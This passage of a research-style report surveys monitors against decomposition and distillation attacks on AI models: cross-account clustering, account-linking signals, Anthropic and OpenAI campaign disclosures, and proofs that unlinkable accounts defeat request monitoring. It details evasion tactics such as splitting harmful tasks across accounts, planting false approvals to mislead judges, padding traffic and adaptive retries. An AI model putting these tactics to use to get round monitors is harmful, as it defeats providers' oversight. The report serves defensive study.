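2. A second model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares the vector with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar transcripts from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
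3. The cluster stores the transcript with its score. The system removes duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
4. The system calls a judge if the request's own score is high but not high enough for immediate refusal. It also calls the judge if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of its earlier transcripts are suspicious individually.
5. The judge reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious transcripts, each labelled by session, and allows or refuses the request. Its instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

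The sum in step 4 lets moderate signals accumulate. Three transcripts that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 might each pass alone, but their sum of 1.6 would exceed a threshold of 1.5.

Clusters also reduce the amount of computation. Comparing a new request with every stored transcript takes work proportional to the number of transcripts, and regrouping them all takes work proportional to the square of that number. This system compares the request only with the cluster centres. If 100,000 transcripts formed 1,000 clusters, it would make 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

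### How much the online monitor caught

The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They compared their system with an ordinary monitor that used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same safety instructions. In the table, a campaign is one entire attack.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
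|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in each comparison, but its error rates would be hard to accept in a real service. At a false refusal rate of 1.47%, a provider handling a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse a request in 14,700 of them. Some of these errors may come from the test's policy, which forbade all exploit exercises and which the judge's instructions describe as likely to block legitimate security work. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

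A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the timing of the refusal matters too. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the measured delay was 25.4 attacker steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one, a reduction of about 30%. The researchers counted the full length of a missed campaign as its delay. Some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, so the figures don't measure how much sooner the stateful monitor caught campaigns that both monitors detected.

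For about 99% of requests, the stateful monitor was almost as fast as the ordinary one because the system rarely called the judge. Most of the extra delay came from the slowest 1%. Storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the system for two months, with access to its scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The system split some attacks between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review, and sometimes kept ambiguous transcripts in a cluster so long that they caused false alarms. In response, the researchers let the system draw on several related clusters for a single request and changed how it selects evidence.

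The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed for, because testers reused variants of the same attack across sessions and accounts. It caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers planted false evidence, such as invented approvals, to mislead the judge. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

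### Blocking at the right moment

A monitor can also act too early, since blocking the first odd request might interrupt harmless work. Blocking after the damage is done is useless. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a "harm window" in each simulated attack, which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 or 71 would earn no credit because it falls outside that window.

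In decomposition attacks, the window had a median length of 10 messages. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these attacks from harmless work very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 configurations were poor at placing their first flag inside the window. Each attack took place within one conversation, where the monitor could read every piece. Timing the first flag correctly is probably harder when the pieces are spread across accounts.

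### What each design needs

The designs differ in what they assume about accounts, and this affects what they have to store.

| Design | Assumption about accounts | What it stores | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image history per account (Chen and colleagues) | New accounts are costly to open | A code for each recent image | A search of the account's history for each image |
| Shared image store (*Blacklight*) | None | Fingerprints of all customers' images, with a daily reset | A quick lookup for each image |
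| Rolling window (Brown and colleagues) | One stable account per attacker | About 30 recent requests | A judge call for each check |
| Buffer (Brown and colleagues) | One stable account per attacker | The 30 most suspicious requests | A score for each request, plus a judge call for each check |
| Inventory (Isak and Dressman) | One stable account per attacker | A list of components obtained | A model's reading of each session, plus experts' time |
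| Clusters across users (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues) | None, but the pieces must be similar in meaning | Cluster centres and suspicious transcripts from many users | A score and a vector for each request, plus occasional judge calls |

A provider could extend the per-account designs by linking accounts through payment, network or timing evidence and keeping one buffer or inventory for the whole group. Brown and colleagues note that even without such links, rotating between accounts takes effort and may look unusual.

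Clustering requests by meaning avoids the need to link accounts, but it can also group unrelated people. Two strangers who ask about the same software flaw may end up in the same cluster, and the limit proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* means a monitor can't tell from their requests alone whether they are working together.

The designs also differ in what data they must retain. A buffer or cluster has to keep text for a judge to read later, which conflicts with zero-data-retention contracts. An inventory needs to keep only a few marks per user once the model has read the session. But if a customer disputes a flag, a reviewer who has only the marks can't check whether the model read the session correctly.

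## How do providers find accounts that work together?

A provider that knows which accounts belong to one operator can monitor them as if they were a single account. To find them, it looks for features that unrelated customers would rarely share, such as a payment card. Each shared feature can have an innocent cause, so a provider usually needs several before it can conclude much. The best-documented cases come from adversarial distillation, which takes so many requests that operators spread them over hundreds or thousands of accounts.

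### Signals of a shared operator

| Signal | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | The same card pays for several accounts | An employer, a university or a parent pays for several people |
| Network address | Several accounts connect from the same IP address | An office, a mobile network or a privacy service puts many people behind one address |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop or speed up together | Working hours, a homework deadline, or automatic jobs that start on the hour |
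| Prompt template | Requests contain the same unusual wording | A popular tutorial, or an application that adds the same instructions to every user's request |
| Request metadata | Requests carry the same technical details, such as the version and settings of the software that sent them | Many customers use the same programming tool |

A match between accounts is more useful when it is rare. Three accounts that share a home internet address probably belong to one household or one operator, but if 50,000 accounts share a mobile network's address, the match is almost no evidence that they are connected.

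Weak evidence that accounts work together can become convincing when an investigator rules out innocent explanations. While investigating fake accounts on the social network X, OpenAI found that accounts from two clusters had quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. Unrelated people may quote the same popular post, but OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this one, and all appeared to be fake. Accounts in one cluster had also reposted a text that a member of the other had written with ChatGPT.

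### From matches to a network

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flag is right, and it also shows how to combine signals. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 pairs of accounts has the same operator, and that a shared card is 2,000 times as common among such pairs as among other pairs. A shared card then raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, or about 2%. If the accounts also send their requests at the same times, and this is 50 times as common among pairs with one operator, the probability rises to 50%. If they also share a rare prompt template, and this is 20 times as common among such pairs, it rises to about 95%.

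The multiplication works only if each signal adds new information. Colleagues may share a card, an office network and working hours because they have the same employer. In that case, three matches are little more evidence than one, and the calculation above would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

To get from pairs to networks, a provider can build a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts whose combined evidence passes a threshold. Accounts connected by a chain of lines form a candidate network. For example, if account A shares a card with B, B shares a login address with C, and C shares a template with D, then all four are in the same network even though A and D have nothing in common. A graph can therefore uncover accounts that direct comparison would miss, but a single bad link, such as the shared address of a busy privacy service, can also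 join thousands of unrelated accounts. An investigator therefore has to discount common features before drawing the lines.

Researchers who study fake reviews and social media manipulation have used such graphs for years, often to find accounts that act on the same items at about the same time. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) points out that repeated appearances by the same accounts are not suspicious by themselves, since enthusiasts also post a lot. Its method first compares a product's ratings in each period with its usual ratings, without considering who posted them. The result is positive if the ratings differ from the usual ones by more than chance would explain, and negative if they differ by less. An account's score is the sum of the results for the periods in which it posted. An account that posted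 in three periods with results of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.6, while an equally active one with 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 scores zero.

They tested this by adding simulated manipulators to old Amazon reviews. The number of reviews could not separate manipulators from equally active innocent accounts, but the score could, with an AUC of 0.744. In another test, with more than one style of manipulation, they combined the score with a measure of how often accounts acted together. This raised the AUC to 0.874, from 0.750 for the better of the two alone. Reviews are not requests to a language model, but the improvement supports using several independent kinds of evidence. The method works only if manipulators reuse their accounts, so it does not cover operators who can easily discard them.

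### The three campaigns of February 2026

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to its models in China, and it says the three laboratories behind the campaigns got access through relays.

The campaign attributed to DeepSeek was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges. Its requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against set criteria, and rephrase politically sensitive questions to pass censorship. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods across the accounts. It concluded that a single system was dividing the work among them, probably to get more requests through and avoid detection. It used request metadata to trace the accounts to individual researchers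 at the laboratory.

Moonshot's campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges, mostly about coding, data analysis and using software tools. It used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes, which made the coordination harder to see. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot because metadata matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

The largest campaign, MiniMax's, had over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Many unrelated customers also try a new model on its first day, but they would be unlikely to switch together in such numbers while still asking for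 the same narrow set of skills.

Anthropic lists the signals that tied accounts to each other only in DeepSeek's case. For Moonshot and MiniMax, most of the published evidence links a group of accounts to a named company. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms. Such corroboration is valuable because one provider's records cover only part of a campaign. The relays, including the one with more than 20,000 accounts, spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

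The averages also suggest that the campaigns differed in structure. The three campaigns together had 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account for the whole period. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each, and the remaining accounts must have averaged fewer.

### Larger campaigns and shared accounts

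By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including all three from February. The largest, attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

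Anthropic found that Alibaba's software had added the same prompt to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The accounts were in two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. These measures weaken several of the signals in the table above, but they don't hide the shared prompt. After Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

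Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The same relay services operated the accounts, but the accounts did not all serve one customer. A graph that correctly shows who runs the accounts can therefore still mislead an investigator about who wrote the requests.

Anthropic found that someone had used a Claude account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was created with a random email address shortly before use, and its operator logged in through proxies (intermediate computers) that a banned group of accounts had also used. That link helped identify the account as a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had produced the whole application in about an hour, and those messages were among tens of thousands that the account exchanged with Claude within days.

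Sometimes the laboratory has no account for the provider to find. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no visible connection to it. An investigator who linked the relay's accounts would find the shell company, but would need further evidence to connect it to MiniMax.

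### Removing whole networks

Because relays replace accounts so quickly, Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together, rather than one by one. OpenAI has adopted a similar policy. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) covers both protecting individual requests and disrupting coordinated campaigns. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the document by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI removes entire networks of accounts once it has identified them. It removes thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, with a marked increase since the summer. OpenAI says it aims to leave distillers with less material and to make collecting it slower and more expensive.

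The number of removed accounts is a poor measure of success. It rises when detection improves, but also when more attackers arrive or the same attackers open new accounts faster. It also doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to innocent customers, which matters more when one wrong link can get a whole group of accounts removed.

OpenAI combines the removals with defences that work whichever account sends the request, which reduces what an operator can take through accounts that nobody has linked yet. Most of these defences protect the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users because it is especially useful for training another model, and it was the target of a campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. 新智元 reports that in tests with six AI models as attackers, attempts to extract protected reasoning from an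 earlier turn of a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its old defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

### Why a volume limit misses a relay

The simplest way to find distillation is to look for accounts that send too many requests. Whether this works depends on how thinly the operator spreads them:

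requests per account per day = total requests / (accounts × days)

The next table applies this to four campaigns in Anthropic's September disclosure. Besides Alibaba's, they are Zhipu's extraction of Claude's reasoning, Xiaomi's replaying of its own users' conversations through Claude, and a relay that Moonshot ran. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

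| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 3,500 | about 90 | about 480 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

The figures are approximate. Anthropic's count of 3,500 accounts is for Alibaba's peak, when each sent about 860 requests a day, and the total number of accounts over three months was probably higher. But even with 8,500 accounts, the average would be about 200. Zhipu's figure is correct only if the 273 accounts sent all the requests.

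Suppose a provider reviews every account that sends more than 100 requests a day. A typical Alibaba account sends almost five times that many, but a typical account in Moonshot's relay sends about as many as someone who asks a chatbot a few questions at work. To catch the relay, the provider would have to lower the limit to five. If the service had a million other customers and half of them sent more than five requests a day, the provider would have to review about 505,000 accounts, of which only about 1% would belong to the relay.

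The higher limit is still useful because it makes large campaigns more expensive. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.7 million requests a day, so keeping every account under 100 requests a day would have taken about 17,000 accounts instead of 3,500. But the limit would also put many honest businesses on the review list.

A relay is also difficult to find from the content of its requests. Moonshot's customers were real people asking their own questions, so their requests were as varied as ordinary traffic. That leaves providers with signals about the accounts themselves. Anthropic identifies members of relay networks from metadata and irregular activity. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

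### What the requests alone can reveal

If an operator also hides the payment, network and device signals, the provider still has the text of the requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examined how much a provider could learn from that text. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each disguised IP address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then fixed the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks.

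In each test, 50 accounts under one operator replaced 50 ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, the same as a typical user. No volume limit could have found them. The detectors worked roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns each request into a vector, and the system summarises each account's week as a pattern of topics.
2. The system adjusts the pattern for the topics that were popular in the previous four weeks.
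3. It compares all the accounts with each other and picks out the group whose topics depart from normal in the same direction.
4. It scores how concentrated the group's requests are.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

The threshold has to come from whole past weeks because ordinary users also act in similar ways. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send templated requests from several accounts. The detector can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

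Three versions of the detector differed in how they chose the group in step 3. The two-scale version gave more weight to accounts with a narrow range of topics. An operator could defeat it by padding each account with natural requests, which made each account look less unusual on its own. The hollowed version used only the direction of each account's departure from normal, not its size. If padding shrinks an account's departure from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3), for example, the departure still points the same way as those of its partner accounts. The multi-outlier version scored up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

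The table gives the share of the later test weeks in which each version raised the alarm.

| What the accounts sent | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a training dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with half the requests replaced by natural ones | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' requests, chosen to include more maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| A standard maths test, run by an innocent team from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
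| Only ordinary traffic | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Comparing accounts improved detection, since monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns during development. However, in the fourth row, a team that tests a model from ten accounts triggers the alarm as often as a distiller does, because the detectors respond to a coordinated change of topic, whatever its purpose.

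The other results are also better than a real provider could expect. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each window, whereas among 100,000 customers they would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector with both a low false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate. The detectors also did worse when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, because the system came to treat it as normal. The hollowed detector's success fell from 98% to 32%, and the multi-outlier detector's fell from 89% to zero.

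A relay is even harder to detect. Suppose innocent groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Then no test of the requests can catch the campaign in more than a share α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 50%, the limit is 2%. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might be detectable, for instance because it mixes many people's conversations in one account.

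Staying hidden did make campaigns less useful to operators without customers of their own. Khilar trained a small model on the material from each campaign and tested it on school maths problems. With 3,000 requests, the openly detectable campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. The undetected operator ran short of requests that were both useful and natural. A relay doesn't have this shortage, because its customers supply natural requests. The result comes from one small model and one test, however, and the disguise did not reduce the gains for models that could already do the maths and only had to learn the answer format.

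The content of requests is much more useful for finding linked accounts once the provider has already linked some of them using other evidence. When Khilar gave the system 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. In a campaign of 50 accounts, that means starting with 15 and finding at least 48. Khilar assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds, so the real figure would be lower. The result still suggests that it makes sense to use payment or network records to identify some of the accounts and the content of requests to help find the rest.

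### Slowing accounts down to see what happens

Khilar also proposed an experiment to test a suspected group. The provider would slow some of the group's accounts during randomly chosen periods and check whether other accounts take over the work. An operator with a queue of work to finish has a reason to send more requests through its other accounts when some become slow, while unrelated customers do not.

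Choosing the weeks at random lets the provider calculate how likely a result is to occur by chance. Suppose the provider slows one group of accounts in six of twelve weeks, and the other accounts send an average of 1,400 requests in slow weeks and 1,000 in normal ones. There are 924 ways to choose six weeks out of twelve. If the weeks actually chosen give a larger difference than any of the other 923 choices, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 924, or about 0.1%. The calculation holds even if customers' habits change over the year, and an attacker can't invalidate it by slowly changing the traffic beforehand.

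In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Real operators also switch routes automatically when a provider tries to block one, according to a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. But the test also flagged legitimate teams 82% to 98% of the time if their software switched to a backup account when one became slow. Companies build such backups so that their products keep working during a fault. The test correctly detects that the accounts share an operator, but it can't distinguish a distiller from a hospital running a booking system.

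The experiment is also slow. Its twelve weekly periods take about three months, as long as Alibaba's entire campaign by Anthropic's measurement, and any innocent customers in the suspected group would get worse service during that time. The experiment also can't detect work that moves to another company's model. A provider could still use it to check a link that the other evidence leaves in doubt, as long as a person then finds out what the accounts are for.

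## What can a monitor do when accounts cannot be linked?

If an operator's accounts share no payment, network or device evidence, a provider may be unable to distinguish them from unrelated users' accounts. A monitor then has to judge requests without evidence of which ones come from the same operator. It can still stop some attacks, but usually only by refusing many harmless requests too.

### Why one actor can pose as many

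*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies networks in which computers share work or store copies of each other's files. Such a network can survive a few dishonest members, but cannot survive one member posing as most of the others. Without a central authority, a computer can tell that two identities belong to different parties only if they do something together that one party could not do alone.

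A network could try to limit how many identities one party can present by giving each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But Douceur proved that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still present ρ identities, so a server 500 times as fast as the slowest laptop can present 500 identities. Unless the network tests all identities at the same moment, there is no limit, because the same server can pass the test repeatedly under different identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough identities to supply the required vouchers can use them to vouch for any number of others.

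Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system could meet. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them. According to the survey, the authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must find and revoke stolen identities.

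An AI provider is in a better position than a computer in Douceur's network. It decides who gets an account, and it can rely on card issuers, phone companies and governments to vouch for people. It can therefore link accounts, but the links are only as reliable as those outside parties. Douceur warned that systems often depend on such parties without their designers realising it. A system that identifies computers by IP address, for instance, depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and an unrelated change in allocation can undermine it.

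### Two ways to group the same requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines what a monitor can do about accounts that the provider has failed to link. It defines a linkable group as a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, routing or other metadata, and an access coalition as a set of requests whose answers end up with one party.

If the interactions a stateful monitor can link all come from one party, and include everything that party has asked, the monitor can add up what the party has obtained and refuse the last piece of a harmful task. Often these conditions don't hold. One attacker may control many groups of accounts that the monitor can't link to each other, and one company account may serve dozens of employees who never share their answers.

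Requests alone can't reveal which accounts are working together. The proof compares two imaginary worlds. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of code, A, B and C, each of which also has ordinary uses, and three accounts ask for one piece each. In one world, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers. The account details and the wording, order and timing of the requests are the same in both worlds.

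If the same monitor runs in both worlds, with the same random numbers if it uses any, it starts with the same information and so makes the same first decision. It then has the same information for the second decision, and so on. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in one world and nothing harmful happens in the other.

Classifier scores, summaries, draft answers and even a model retrained on the traffic all come from the same record, so they are also identical in both worlds.

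### The price of blocking

A monitor that can't tell the two worlds apart can still refuse some requests for A, but this also burdens other users who want A. The researchers calculated the smallest possible burden on those users. They assumed that the monitor has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request provides. The attacker chooses every request in advance and gets one attempt at each piece. Other users send harmless requests for the same pieces. These "matched requests" are indistinguishable from the attacker's.

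Stopping a task takes only one blocked piece, so the monitor does best to choose the piece with the fewest matched requests. Let D be the total of these smallest numbers over all tasks, which is how many matched requests the monitor must block to stop every task. If it blocks the attacker's request with probability r, it also blocks each matched request for that piece with probability r, because it can't tell them apart. The expected number of matched requests it blocks, B, is therefore at least r × D, and the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

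attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

In the paper's balanced case, 91 tasks need 365 pieces in total, and each piece has one matched request. The monitor has to block one piece per task, so D is 91. Stopping all 91 tasks therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. If the provider will refuse only 1% of the matched requests, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

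An attacker who can try again does better. If β is the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, R the number of attempts allowed at each piece, and d the share of harmless users it would have to shut out to stop every task (here 91/365), the formula becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

| Harmless requests blocked | Attack success, one attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts |
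|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 59.9% | 78.9% | 91.3% |
| 24.9% | 0% | 42.9% | 75.0% |

To stop an attacker who makes five attempts, the monitor has to block all five, and an honest user who keeps trying also gets blocked five times. The increase therefore appears only if the provider counts refused requests. If the provider instead counts honest users who never get an answer, and shuts out 1% of them, attack success stays at 96% no matter how many attempts it allows.

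Retries also show the attacker which requests get through, while the monitor receives no feedback on whether the requests it blocked were part of an attack. In simulations, an attacker that applied a standard learning algorithm to the monitor's decisions alone had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that did not adapt.

### Ten policies on real requests

The researchers then tested working monitors on cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They included a task only if two commercial models refused it when it was complete, the attacker's own model failed at it alone, the protected service answered every piece when asked for it separately, and the combined answers passed automatic tests. The main set had 91 tasks and 11,393 matched requests, and the researchers checked each matched request by running the code it produced. A monitor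 could refuse at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated everyday requests.

The table gives results for one attempt on the 21 tasks reserved for the main evaluation. The first five rows cover the ten policies, and the last row is a reference that no provider could build from requests alone.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
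| A judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Three other monitors | 93.9% to 94.6% | 1.3% to 1.4%, over the limit |
| Four other monitors | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request provides, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3%, over the limit |
| The same knowledge, plus who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the monitor has information about who combines the answers, and having it removes the entire burden on harmless users. When the monitor with exact knowledge kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with new accounts always succeeded.

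The monitors were also tested on 11 further task families that they had not been trained or tuned on. When each attack request had many matched requests, every policy within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. When each attack request had only one matched request, the judge with a summary held the success rate to about 40% at first, but the rate rose to 84% by the fifth attempt.

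Five of eight scoring methods separated relevant requests from everyday traffic with an AUC of 0.97 or more, so the monitors were not simply bad at reading requests. Several also appeared to separate attack requests from matched ones almost perfectly, but the researchers then noticed that every matched request began with the same 162 characters. Without that introduction, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, about the level of guessing.

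### Why earlier tests looked better

A few months earlier, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported much better results in *TwinGate*, without using any account data. They trained a neural network to give similar codes to the pieces of one harmful plan, even if they looked very different. The system blocks a request whose code is close to that of an earlier request. To protect harmless users who repeat themselves, it first looks for a near-duplicate of the request and, if it finds one, reuses the earlier decision. It caught more than 76% of harmful plans and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

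In the later experiment, which shares a lead author with the TwinGate work, the same system blocked nothing at any setting that met both limits. At settings that met only the limit on matched requests, it refused 43% to 63% of everyday traffic. Part of the problem was that the first version of the test gave the system only about 4% of each request to read. In a repaired version, the system recognised relevant requests better but still blocked nothing within the limits.

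The choice of harmless requests probably explains much of the remaining difference. Sun and colleagues took theirs from general collections of instructions and conversations, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their clustering monitor against ordinary coding and web browsing. Few of those users would have asked for the same things as an attacker. Both tests show that a monitor can pick out unusual requests that resemble each other, which is useful when hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make them.

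### When familiar customers make defence possible

A monitor can stop attacks while refusing far fewer requests if the harmless users who want a particular piece keep returning through accounts that the provider recognises. It can then allow requests from familiar accounts and refuse the first request from an unfamiliar one. In the most favourable arrangement of the 11,393 matched requests, this stopped every one-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of the requests. If every harmless user also came through a new account, the monitor refused 17.5%.

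Real customers are probably somewhere in between. In tests of 800 random groupings with a limit of 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%, with nine in ten results between 36% and 91%. Retries weakened the defence here too. Two simple monitors held a fixed attack to average success rates of 8.75% and 0% within the limits, but a single retry raised both to about 99%.

Favouring familiar accounts is also hard on honest newcomers. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1998) analysed a game in which players meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a reputation. The paper proves that no other stable arrangement in the game produces significantly more cooperation. Some mistreatment of newcomers therefore results from how easily players can change their names, and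 established players can't remove it by adopting a fairer rule.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

In the theory, attackers can open new accounts for free, but real accounts cost money, although often not much. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price of a fake phone verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. Attacks in the experiment used about 3.5 accounts per task, so phone checks at those prices would add roughly $1 to $17 per task. These prices are for social media and commercial platforms, and an AI provider may require more than a phone number.

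A small fee per account adds much more to the cost of attacks that need many accounts than to those that need few. A $10 fee would add about $35 to the cost of a decomposition attack of this size, but $53,800 to that of a relay with 5,380 accounts, such as the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot.

The theory also assumes that the attacker leaves no evidence connecting the accounts. Anthropic's investigations show that even well-funded operators sometimes leave such evidence. The theory's limits apply to whatever the provider has failed to link. No public dataset records which real users secretly combine their answers, so the experiment can't show how often attackers hide completely.

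Not every harmful task splits cleanly, either. The researchers screened 491 tasks, and 262 (53%) worked when the attacker's model divided them and combined the answers. The others failed because some of the code, or the combined result, did not run. All were programming tasks, chosen partly because a computer can check the results. The share could be very different in biology or chemistry.

The attack's need for matched requests, which are harmless requests for the same pieces, matters even more. If nobody has a harmless use for one necessary piece, the monitor can block that piece without affecting honest users, and the attack fails. This is more likely for a specialised step in making a weapon than for a common programming function. Tasks that share pieces are also easier to stop, because blocking one piece can disrupt several tasks. When the researchers made tasks share 80% of their pieces,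 the share of matched requests that had to be blocked to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

A provider might also disagree with the 1% limit. In one of the experiment's traffic mixes, matched requests were only 0.061% of all harmless requests. Refusing a quarter of them was enough for the monitor with exact knowledge to stop every attack in that group of tasks, and would affect only about 155 of every million harmless requests. But those refusals would all fall on people doing similar work, such as security engineers, and their number would grow as the provider added tasks to its list. No real monitor has exact knowledge of what each request provides, either.

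### Adding the missing evidence

The researchers suggest several remedies, all of which add information or restrict what an attacker can combine. The most direct is to link accounts reliably. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer give each person one credential, which the person can use to prove to a service that they are real and have not used the credential there before. A service that allowed one account per credential could keep a history for each person without learning anyone's name. However, the limit is one credential per issuer, so a service that accepts five issuers might give one person five accounts. People may also steal or buy others' credentials.

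Some other privacy tools are designed to limit how much each person can do without linking their requests. Mozilla (2026) describes Apple's Private Access Tokens, which come in limited batches and let a user visit websites without the visits being linked. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a similar arrangement for paid services, including language models, in which users put down a deposit. Users who stay within the limits remain anonymous, while those who exceed them reveal a secret key and can lose the deposit. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft technical standard, acknowledges that its design allows rate limits but not lists of banned users or audits of a bot's behaviour.

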